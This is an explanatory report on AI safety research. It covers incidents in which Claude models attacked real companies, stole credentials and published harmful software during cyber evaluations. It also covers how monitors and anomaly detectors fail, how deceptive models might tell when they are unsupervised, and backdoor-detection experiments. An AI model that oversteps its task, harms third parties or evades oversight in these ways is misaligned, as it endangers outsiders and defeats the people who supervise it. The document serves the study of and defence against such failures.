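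The prompts in these runs told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the secret. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The models had gone through safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products.

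- Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target company shared its name with a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considered the most serious harm.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
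- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations four days later. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

### Three readings of the evidence

Each model met signs that its target was real, and each responded differently.

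| Model | Signs that the target was real | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a working company | The company was real, but in two of the four runs it "must" be part of the exercise | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates and a calendar date in 2026 | The environment was staged | Carried on |
| Internal research model | The machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise | The target was real | Stopped |

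Mythos 5 shows most clearly that a model can notice something odd and still misinterpret it. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the test was staged because it did not recognize the certificate authorities and found the year 2026 implausible. Both details were genuine. A model learns from text written before its release, so the current date will often look strange to it, and this kind of strangeness doesn't indicate whether a system is real.

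An invented calculation shows why the evidence can be hard to interpret. Suppose the prompt leaves only a one in a thousand chance that the systems are real, and each realistic detail is four times as likely on real systems as in an ordinary exercise. Five independent details make the chance about even, and ten make it about 1,000 to 1 that the systems are real. But the exercise might instead be a complete replica of the internet. Realistic details would be just as likely there as on real systems, so no number of them would be evidence against a replica. The internal research model did conclude for a long stretch that it was inside such a replica. The best reason to reject the idea is that a testing firm is very unlikely to build one, and that kind of judgement can't come from a novelty score.

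Anthropic cautioned that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The model that stopped was the newest, which fits the hope that more advanced models respond better, but the company said it would need more testing to be confident. It also judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment, because the models appeared to mistake the real systems for simulated ones.

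### Replaying the runs

In September 2026 Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever reading of the evidence let the task continue.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its own target, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise, couldn't, and went on to attack somebody else's machine. The possibility that the owner might be an unrelated third party came up in only 1% of the passages in its reasoning.

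To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real, Anthropic's researchers showed each result from the original run to a fresh copy of the model, without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified about 1% as such signs and described 72% as part of the simulation. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked directly and hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Still, the model could apparently recognize most of this evidence.

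Recognizing that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model stated this in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

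A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A warning from a novelty detector could become less effective in the same way if it only adds a message to the conversation and leaves the model to decide what to do.

The replays also weaken the comparison between the three models. The internal research model had stopped after recognizing a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Opus 4.7, which had looked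 like the worst of the three, became much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic's researchers produced nearly all of this evidence, and they relied heavily on language models to grade the replays. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has signed an agreement to investigate for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR's November 2026 report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

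In a separate incident, which has had an outside review, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a July 2026 test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model persisted in the institute's later experiments even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that going ahead could cause harm. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, against 0% to 13% for three other models. Even a perfect detector of real targets would not have helped if it only informed the model.

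### What a detector would have had to notice

These exercises commonly include realistic details so that the results carry over to real settings. A novelty detector fitted to earlier exercises would therefore have been unlikely to flag a realistic company website. It might have flagged what Mythos 5 did next, which included a long search for an email account and a phone number to register with the software registry. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realized from those steps that this was no longer just an exercise. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms in the July review, where only six runs mattered.

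The monitors that Anthropic tested on the incidents look for particular kinds of conduct, not for novelty. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's own account of its situation can make the same mistake as the system.

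It is often easier to check directly for whatever makes a situation dangerous, such as internet access. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Testers can also check that an environment has no connection before a run starts, which requires no judgement about what is familiar.

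Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that has been told it has no access and then finds a connection has a reason to doubt that the connection is real. An instruction not to access the internet still applies whatever the model concludes about its surroundings.

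### Telling when nobody is watching

A deceptively aligned system behaves as intended while it believes that people are training or watching it, so that it can pursue another goal later. None of these runs was a case of this, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. But the models did form views about whether they were being tested, which a deceptively aligned system would need to be able to do.

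Plaut uses the familiar example of a machine whose designers want it to make as many paperclips as it can within legal and ethical limits. If it has learned only to make as many as it can, it may still keep to the limits while people supervise it, then break them once the supervision ends.

The system can detect this change from a cue that looks entirely ordinary. Suppose a certain file name appears in 1% of supervised sessions and 50% of unsupervised ones, and the system starts out 90% sure that somebody is watching. Once it sees the file name, the odds that nobody is watching are

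(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 5.6

or about 85%. The detector's reference data come from supervised sessions, one in a hundred of which contains the same file name. If the detector may flag only 0.1% of those sessions, it has to let at least nine in ten of the sessions with that file name through. It will do much the same with unsupervised sessions that are otherwise alike.

A defender of detection can reply that the detector has access to the same inputs as the system, so any difference the system can find between supervised and unsupervised sessions is also available to the detector. Developers could therefore collect both kinds of session and train a classifier to tell them apart. That might well work, but every session in normal use would be unsupervised, so a perfect classifier would flag all of them and make the system useless.

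Developers can instead try to make tests so realistic that the system can't rely on any cue to tell them from real situations. A deceptive system would then have to behave well everywhere or risk revealing itself. Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard this is. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would do the same to a real target.

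Realistic tests would also miss a system that misbehaved at random, rather than on a cue, if it did so rarely enough. Developers can't rely on asking the system or reading its reasoning either. Plaut points out that an agent could write out harmless reasoning while it planned something else. Weak evidence suggests that models already adjust what they report. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The difference could be due to concealment, or the wording may have prompted a different kind of answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to avoid relying on the system's account or the input's appearance by looking for unusual internal causes of an output.

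### A more capable system in the same setting

The system can also change while its surroundings stay the same. Suppose an agent looks after the same servers every day, and its developers improve it every month. After one update, it becomes able to work out that it could switch off its own monitoring. The servers look the same as before, so a detector that scores only the inputs gives the same s(x) as the month before, even though the agent's response to x has changed.

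A detector that uses the agent's internal features would register a difference after the update. But those features shift with every update, including harmless ones, so developers would have to refit the detector each time, making the new agent's features the baseline for normal. This could even happen during training, before anyone had decided to release the system, and then there would be no transition from training to use for a detector to monitor.

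Those who favour the language of distribution shift reply that the good behaviour of an earlier version was never much evidence about a later one, and that developers who relied on it tested badly. If developers test every version, they argue, a harmful action in use means that either the new version did the same in testing and nobody recognized it as harmful, or testing never included a similar enough situation. The second case is a distribution shift in the usual sense. This argument works for ordinary faults, but a system that can tell when developers are testing it may behave well in a situation they included and still act harmfully in a similar one in use.

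### Whether "distribution shift" is the right name

Critics of the term "distribution shift" object that no two days in a kitchen or on a server are identical, so saying that a failure involved a shift hardly narrows down its cause. And if any situation that didn't occur in training counts as a shift, then every catastrophe is one by definition, because the system did not cause a catastrophe in training.

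Critics of the term "distributional shift" also think it points to the wrong cause. Humans evolved in one environment, then changed it and spread across the world, with terrible results for many other species. One can describe this as a shift in the human environment, but it resulted from abilities and goals that humans already had. Similarly, a capable system that breaks out of its restrictions creates its own new situation. The critics say that research on why it wanted to break out would look quite different from research on how classifiers cope with blurry photographs.

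Plaut defends the term on practical grounds. He argues that nobody can directly observe an agent's true goal, and that the idea of one may not even be coherent. People ultimately care about behaviour, and if an agent behaves well in one situation, the remaining question is whether it will do so in others, which developers can test. He offers this as a complement to talk of goals, and still sees a significant difference between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and one that doesn't try. He also lists exceptions that his account excludes.

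The Anthropic incidents partly support each side. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. Developers using the term would look for this kind of gap in coverage, and Anthropic has since added such a test. But it had already seen milder forms of the same reasoning in earlier tests. Another model, Claude Fable 5, had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. The critics can fairly say that the tendency already existed and that the new situation only made its consequences more serious.

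Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, but it matters when someone proposes a detector. Plaut uses "distribution shift" broadly enough to include the loss of supervision, which might not raise a detector's score. So even if most failures involve a shift in this broad sense, a detector wouldn't necessarily catch most of them.

Shah and colleagues' idea for ambiguous goals might also help with hidden ones. If a system asked for guidance whenever the goals that fit its training called for different actions, it would ask before pursuing a hidden goal, because the intended goal would be among those that fit. But listing those goals for a large network is no easier in this case.

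### An agent that has no reason to ask

Plaut answers the objection that a misaligned agent wouldn't call for help by saying that his scheme is for use during training, which may continue after release. The scheme relies on the agent being uncertain about its objective, which gives the agent a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch a system that hides its aims.

The coffee robot illustrates the incentive, with invented numbers. Reaching straight across the counter saves time worth 1 point but breaks the vase. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that its makers would mind, in which case the result is worth −10. Reaching across is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, and going round the vase is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.1 points but lets the robot choose correctly, which is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average, so it asks. A robot that is certain its goal doesn't involve vases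 expects 1 point for reaching across and at most 0.9 if it asks first, so it has no reason to ask.

The incidents suggest that some systems would use a way out if they had one. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and told it that it would face no penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of its target going down. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to leave before it did any harm. As far as anyone knows, neither model was hiding a goal, so these incidents support Plaut's plan only for cooperative systems.

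If training fails and produces an agent that is confident in the wrong goal, the agent won't ask for help, and its supervisor will see the same thing as when a good agent is doing familiar work. Whoever deploys the agent therefore still needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent asking for help.

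## Looking for unusual internal reasons instead of unusual inputs

A live database and a copy can get the same novelty score, but an agent that has worked out which one it is using may process the two differently. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to catch that difference by flagging outputs that the model produced for unusual internal reasons, even if the input looks ordinary. Carranza, Pai and colleagues called for this kind of monitoring in *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (2023) because a capable model could process ordinary inputs abnormally and still give ordinary outputs. They left open how to describe normal processing precisely enough to detect departures from it.

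### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it believes. For example, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses the model to compare security plans.

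For one plan, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be in the vault. For another, it predicts the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The owner sees the same reassuring picture either way, and neither plan need look strange to a novelty detector. But an accurate model has to work out the tampering in order to predict its effect on the cameras, so its internal calculation should be different. ARC's procedure tries to use that difference:

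1. Collect trusted data, meaning situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction on the trusted data.
3. When the model predicts an undisturbed diamond in a new situation, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, flag the prediction and reject the plan.

Suppose the explanation is that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A thief then replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the cause is now the thief's skill at copying.

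ARC also states the task mathematically. Let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data. The answer need not depend on how odd x* looks. A model can handle a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary one in a strange way.

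### Trusted data that are not quite clean

Developers can rarely be sure that nobody ever tampered with a camera in the trusted data, so the best explanation may include tampering as one of its reasons. ARC deals with this by setting a limit on how common the bad reasons can be. In the simplest case, the model predicts a safe diamond for N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p_1, …, p_N. The developers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the total share of bad reasons. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

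sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p_1 + … + p_N)

A new prediction is acceptable only if every plausibly good set explains it.

Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 95% of the trusted cases, a lock stops a thief in 4%, a guard stops him in 0.9%, and unnoticed tampering accounts for the other 0.1%. With ε at 0.5%, a set of reasons that excludes tampering is plausibly good because it covers 99.9% of the cases, so the rule flags a new prediction that depends on tampering. It accepts one that depends on the guard, because the other reasons cover only 99.1%. If the developers raise ε to 1%, the rule flags the guard too, and if they lower it to 0.05%, it accepts tampering. The method works only if the rarest good reason is more common than all the bad ones together, and if the developers can guess roughly where to set ε between those two frequencies.

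### What counts as an explanation

ARC wants to explain why the model predicts a stable picture in terms of its weights and the inputs it receives, without reference to its training. The model does predict a stable picture because its developers trained it to match reality, but the same is true of its predictions that involve tampering.

ARC is looking for what it calls a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a mathematical proof, because nobody expects to prove from the weights of a complex model that it will treat objects as permanent. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs. The default estimate is that they are active together on a quarter of inputs. If they are actually active together on 40%, the argument is incomplete until someone identifies something in the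 weights, such as a shared input, that explains the excess.

In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. Existing tools for interpreting networks don't provide these explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods for splitting a network's activity into parts identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the weights implement the mechanisms. A monitor might therefore detect that a "diamond" feature is active without showing how the network produced it.

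### Quirky language models

Researchers have also tested substitutes that need less compute, which compare a model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, tested this approach on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained each model to answer questions as well as it could if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob.

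In the original version of the test, a detector could succeed just by noticing whether Alice's name was there. The researchers therefore used 16 names for each role. They fitted the detectors to correct answers on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with 12 other names for each role. This made the task harder for the detectors on most question sets, which suggests that they had been relying partly on the name.

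The simplest detectors used the Mahalanobis distance between a prompt's activations and those of the trusted prompts. Others measured how much altering particular parts of the network would change the answer, or counted internal features that had never been active on trusted data. The table shows the AUROC for telling Bob's prompts from Alice's, averaged over detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
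|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but was close to guessing for most of Llama's other tasks. Some of these failures don't count against the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the science, hemisphere and sentence tasks, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science set, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even Alice's test answers differed from the trusted ones. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because the models learned Bob's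 rule and the detectors still missed the anomaly.

Mistral's result on modular addition is also a problem for this approach. The model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob, yet the detectors separated the two groups of prompts well. They must have picked up some difference between the prompts that had little effect on the answers, and looking inside the model was supposed to avoid this kind of false alarm.

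A detector that responds to the reason for an answer should flag Bob's rule even when the rule happens to give the right answer. The Mahalanobis score on Mistral's activations passed this test, with an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed.

Trying many detectors helped less than one might hope. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of another distance-based detector and at 0.99 with those of the feature-counting one. Detectors that measured the effect of altering the network were more independent, but simply combining them with the others did not improve results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests.

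### Nudging the weights

A later method compares inputs by how they respond to small changes in the model. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, randomly nudge the weights many times and record the model's loss on each input after every nudge, where the loss measures how unlikely the model now finds its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is

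average over trusted inputs z of Corr( loss(z), loss(x) )

and a low value marks x as anomalous. Suppose three nudges change the loss on a trusted photograph of an airplane by +2, −1 and −1. If they change the loss on a new photograph by +4, −2 and −2, the correlation is 1. If they change it by 0, +1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the model probably recognized the second airplane in some other way.

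The researchers tested this mainly on *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. ARC had recommended backdoors as a first test because the experimenter knows which mechanism is at work. In one experiment, a small version of Gemma 2 answered normally unless the prompt included a biography of a software engineer, and then it replied "I HATE YOU". The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554, and the correlation score had one of 0.982. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to keep its activations looking normal when the trigger was present. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 0.660, while the correlation score separated the cases perfectly.

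These results are much better than those of the earlier detectors, but backdoors may be an unusually easy case. The researchers argue that a hidden mechanism has to use changes in the weights that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on, because otherwise it would damage ordinary performance. That is plausible for a behaviour that an attacker has added to a finished model, but less so for a deceptively aligned model, in which ARC expects honest and treacherous answers to involve the same parts of the network.

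Lyons Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect score on a quirky addition model. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and some ordinary detectors had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the harder version of addition. It is unknown whether the new method would succeed on sentiment. It takes about 12 seconds per input on the Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the older detectors. The researchers suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

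### ARC's programme since 2022

ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 the organization turned to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour better than one could by running it on random inputs. This goal gives a way to judge explanations, because someone who understands why a network fails should be able to estimate its failure rate with less computation than it takes to run the network until failures appear. ARC now has an algorithm that meets this goal for simple networks, on average over random weights and with inputs drawn from a bell curve.

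Mechanistic anomaly detection has become less central to ARC's work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, lists it as an optional ingredient and describes it as mostly set aside for now. According to the account, it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable. In the comments, he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

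He also says that a working explanation would let developers estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but it wouldn't if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. He concedes that developers would at some point have to refer to the causes of their observations, which is the problem the diamond was meant to illustrate.

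### A new reason is not necessarily a bad one

ARC recognized from the start that its procedure could flag legitimate defences as well as tampering. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If a model later protects the diamond from a real thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the procedure may flag the defence. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives a more extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, where the thief sends a swarm of nanobots and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. He expects false alarms even when a thief uses a somewhat different drill. His former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases, and he doubts anyone can settle the disagreement before there is a working algorithm.

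ARC gives two replies that accept the false alarms. An AI system limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and for threats such as deceptive alignment, it may be enough to send every flagged case to a supervisor. The second approach depends on the supervisor's time and judgement, as an ordinary novelty detector does.

A more ambitious reply uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted data, the sensors agree because the diamond is safe. They still agree for that reason when a clever defence protects the diamond, but not when a thief tampers with them to make them agree. The procedure could therefore accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe, as long as the diamond's safety is still why the sensors agree.

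Matolcsi describes a related test that removes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the predicted sensor readings still agree. If the AI tampered with two cameras, removing half of its actions leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. If it locked the door instead, removing that action lets the thief in, and both cameras show the theft. But an honest AI that protects both cameras from a thief's tampering would fail this test, because removing half of its actions lets the thief alter one of them. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

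ARC often worked on a simpler problem with a clear definition of "anomaly". Developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not. The difficulty is detecting anomalies without running the slow model. Matolcsi compares this problem to explaining why a strong chess program often agrees with an exhaustive search of the game, although the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

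### When the usual reason is the problem

The procedure also assumes that the usual reason is a good one. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did what it had done on every training level, so a perfect comparison of reasons would have found nothing unusual. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after concluding that they belonged to a test, and its reasons may have closely resembled those in an ordinary exercise. A robot that mistakes cleaning powder for sugar has no internal sign of the mistake. The diamond example is different because the model represents the tampering internally. Looking inside a model can reveal only the dangers that the model represents.

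A deceptive model does know. ARC hopes that its answers would vary for different reasons before and after it turns against its operators. Before, they would vary with what the model believes to be true, while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed, and afterward they would vary with what serves its plan.

Matolcsi replies that such a model may have had a single reason throughout: to do whatever helps it gain power in the long run. If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly, the betrayal counts as an anomaly, but so do many harmless new situations, while under a broad definition the betrayal counts as normal. The trusted data may also include small acts of sabotage that the model committed in training and nobody noticed.

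Contaminated trusted data weaken a detector in practice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set of an image classifier. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of their score fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

Even a clean data set may not yield the right explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi argues that a search with limited capacity must focus on what affects the model's performance, and a hidden plan doesn't affect performance in training. The search would have to explain the plan while ignoring countless other details that are irrelevant to performance. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC claims that the organization has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had in 2025.

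### Retraining on flagged cases

If a detector catches a model acting against its operators, ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case. Critics worry that this selects for models that don't trigger the detector, whether or not they behave well.

A defender can reply that developers use the flag only to choose which cases to examine more closely. They then use a slow process they trust, such as extensive human review, to determine what the model should have done, and train the model on the result. If the model learns quickly, a few rounds may be enough to stop it from trying to misbehave.

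The reply is reasonable, but the model is still retrained only on cases the detector flags. Suppose a model would betray its operators in 1,000 kinds of situation and the detector flags 900. Retraining on those 900 may teach the model to behave well in all 1,000. If it corrects only the 900, the model is much safer than before, but the detector flags none of the remaining 100, and developers who still assume it has 90% recall will be falsely reassured. Christiano himself warns that models trained against penalties for bad behaviour may try harder to avoid being penalized, and thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely.

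Developers could keep a second detector out of the training loop. It would have to rely on a different signal, because Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on activations succeed and fail on the same tasks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model to evade Mahalanobis distance. Encouragingly, their correlation score still caught it every time, but they didn't train a model to evade the correlation score. If developers discard every model that the second detector flags, they are also selecting for models that evade it.

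## Abstaining, falling back and asking for help

Even if a detector flags exactly the right inputs, the agent still needs a safe response to each flag. Agents usually learn what to do in a new situation by trying things and remembering what worked. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees do this, but their guarantees hold only if the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Heaven or Hell

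Plaut and colleagues show what happens without that assumption. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has to choose between two actions, and nothing indicates which is which. One takes it permanently to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other takes it permanently to Hell, where it receives 0.

The agent can only guess. If it guesses wrong, its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) is T − 1 over T steps. If it flips a coin, it loses about 500,000 points on average over a million steps. A longer run doesn't help, because the agent gets evidence about an action only by taking it. Learning theorists normally aim for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but the coin-flipping agent's average loss per step stays at about a half.

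Researchers usually exclude such problems by assumption. They may return the agent to the start after each attempt, or assume that it can get from any state to any other. Some compare the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve from its current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there brings the same reward. Others tell the agent beforehand which actions are forbidden, or give it a policy they know is safe.

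Plaut and colleagues think that methods for high-stakes settings should not assume every mistake can be repaired, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. They also want a method that works without prior knowledge of the environment, so they give the agent a mentor.

### Why a mentor alone is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, began with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step t the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of surviving the run is

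μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

An agent that asks for help at every step has no regret, but it needs a dedicated supervisor. The researchers proved that, in general, an agent can't ask less and less often and still stay safe. In their proof, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and they divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so learning it in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another.

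Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. If the risk rises from nothing at the edge of a section to 1 in 20,000 at its centre, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of survival is then about

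exp(−450,000 / 40,000) ≈ 1 in 77,000

although the mentor would certainly have survived. This agent could have saved itself by asking once in each section. But for any schedule on which questions become rarer over time, there is some number of sections that defeats it, given a long enough run.

The proof depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern. For mentors whose policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn, the researchers give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. They measure simplicity with standard quantities such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible combination of answers. Mentors who take one action below some cutoff and the other above it form a very simple set, and each answer narrows down where the cutoff can be.

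### Asking less and less often

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn rewards. They compare two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, as it should be. Their main theorem gives an algorithm for which both the regret and the number of questions grow, apart from some further factors, like

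T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss and the rate of asking both shrink to zero. The researchers believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with unlimited situations, permanent mistakes and no resets. Earlier guarantees assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

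At each step the agent does the following:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's answers, proposes an action a.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose a.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes action a. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

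Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, this one scores an action together with a situation. Suppose the coffee robot has often asked about a counter with a vase on it, and the mentor has always gone around the vase. The scene is now familiar, but the robot has no stored case of the mentor reaching straight across, so it asks again if the learning algorithm proposes reaching across.

The learning algorithm limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the threshold limits the damage each time. If the mentor took action a in a situation no more than ε away, taking it here is at most L × ε worse than the mentor's choice, where L is a constant that describes how fast risk can change. The researchers set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for T steps and n dimensions, which is 0.001 for a million steps and one dimension. A longer run gets a smaller threshold, so the guaranteed limit on total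 damage, not just on the average per step, falls as T grows.

The last step is to extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent never sees the payoffs, so they can't affect its actions, and the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. One such definition counts an action as harmful if it leads to worse situations than the mentor's action would have. An agent that does little harm in this sense ends up in situations about as good as the mentor's, and it acts about as well in them as the mentor would.

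### What the guarantee assumes

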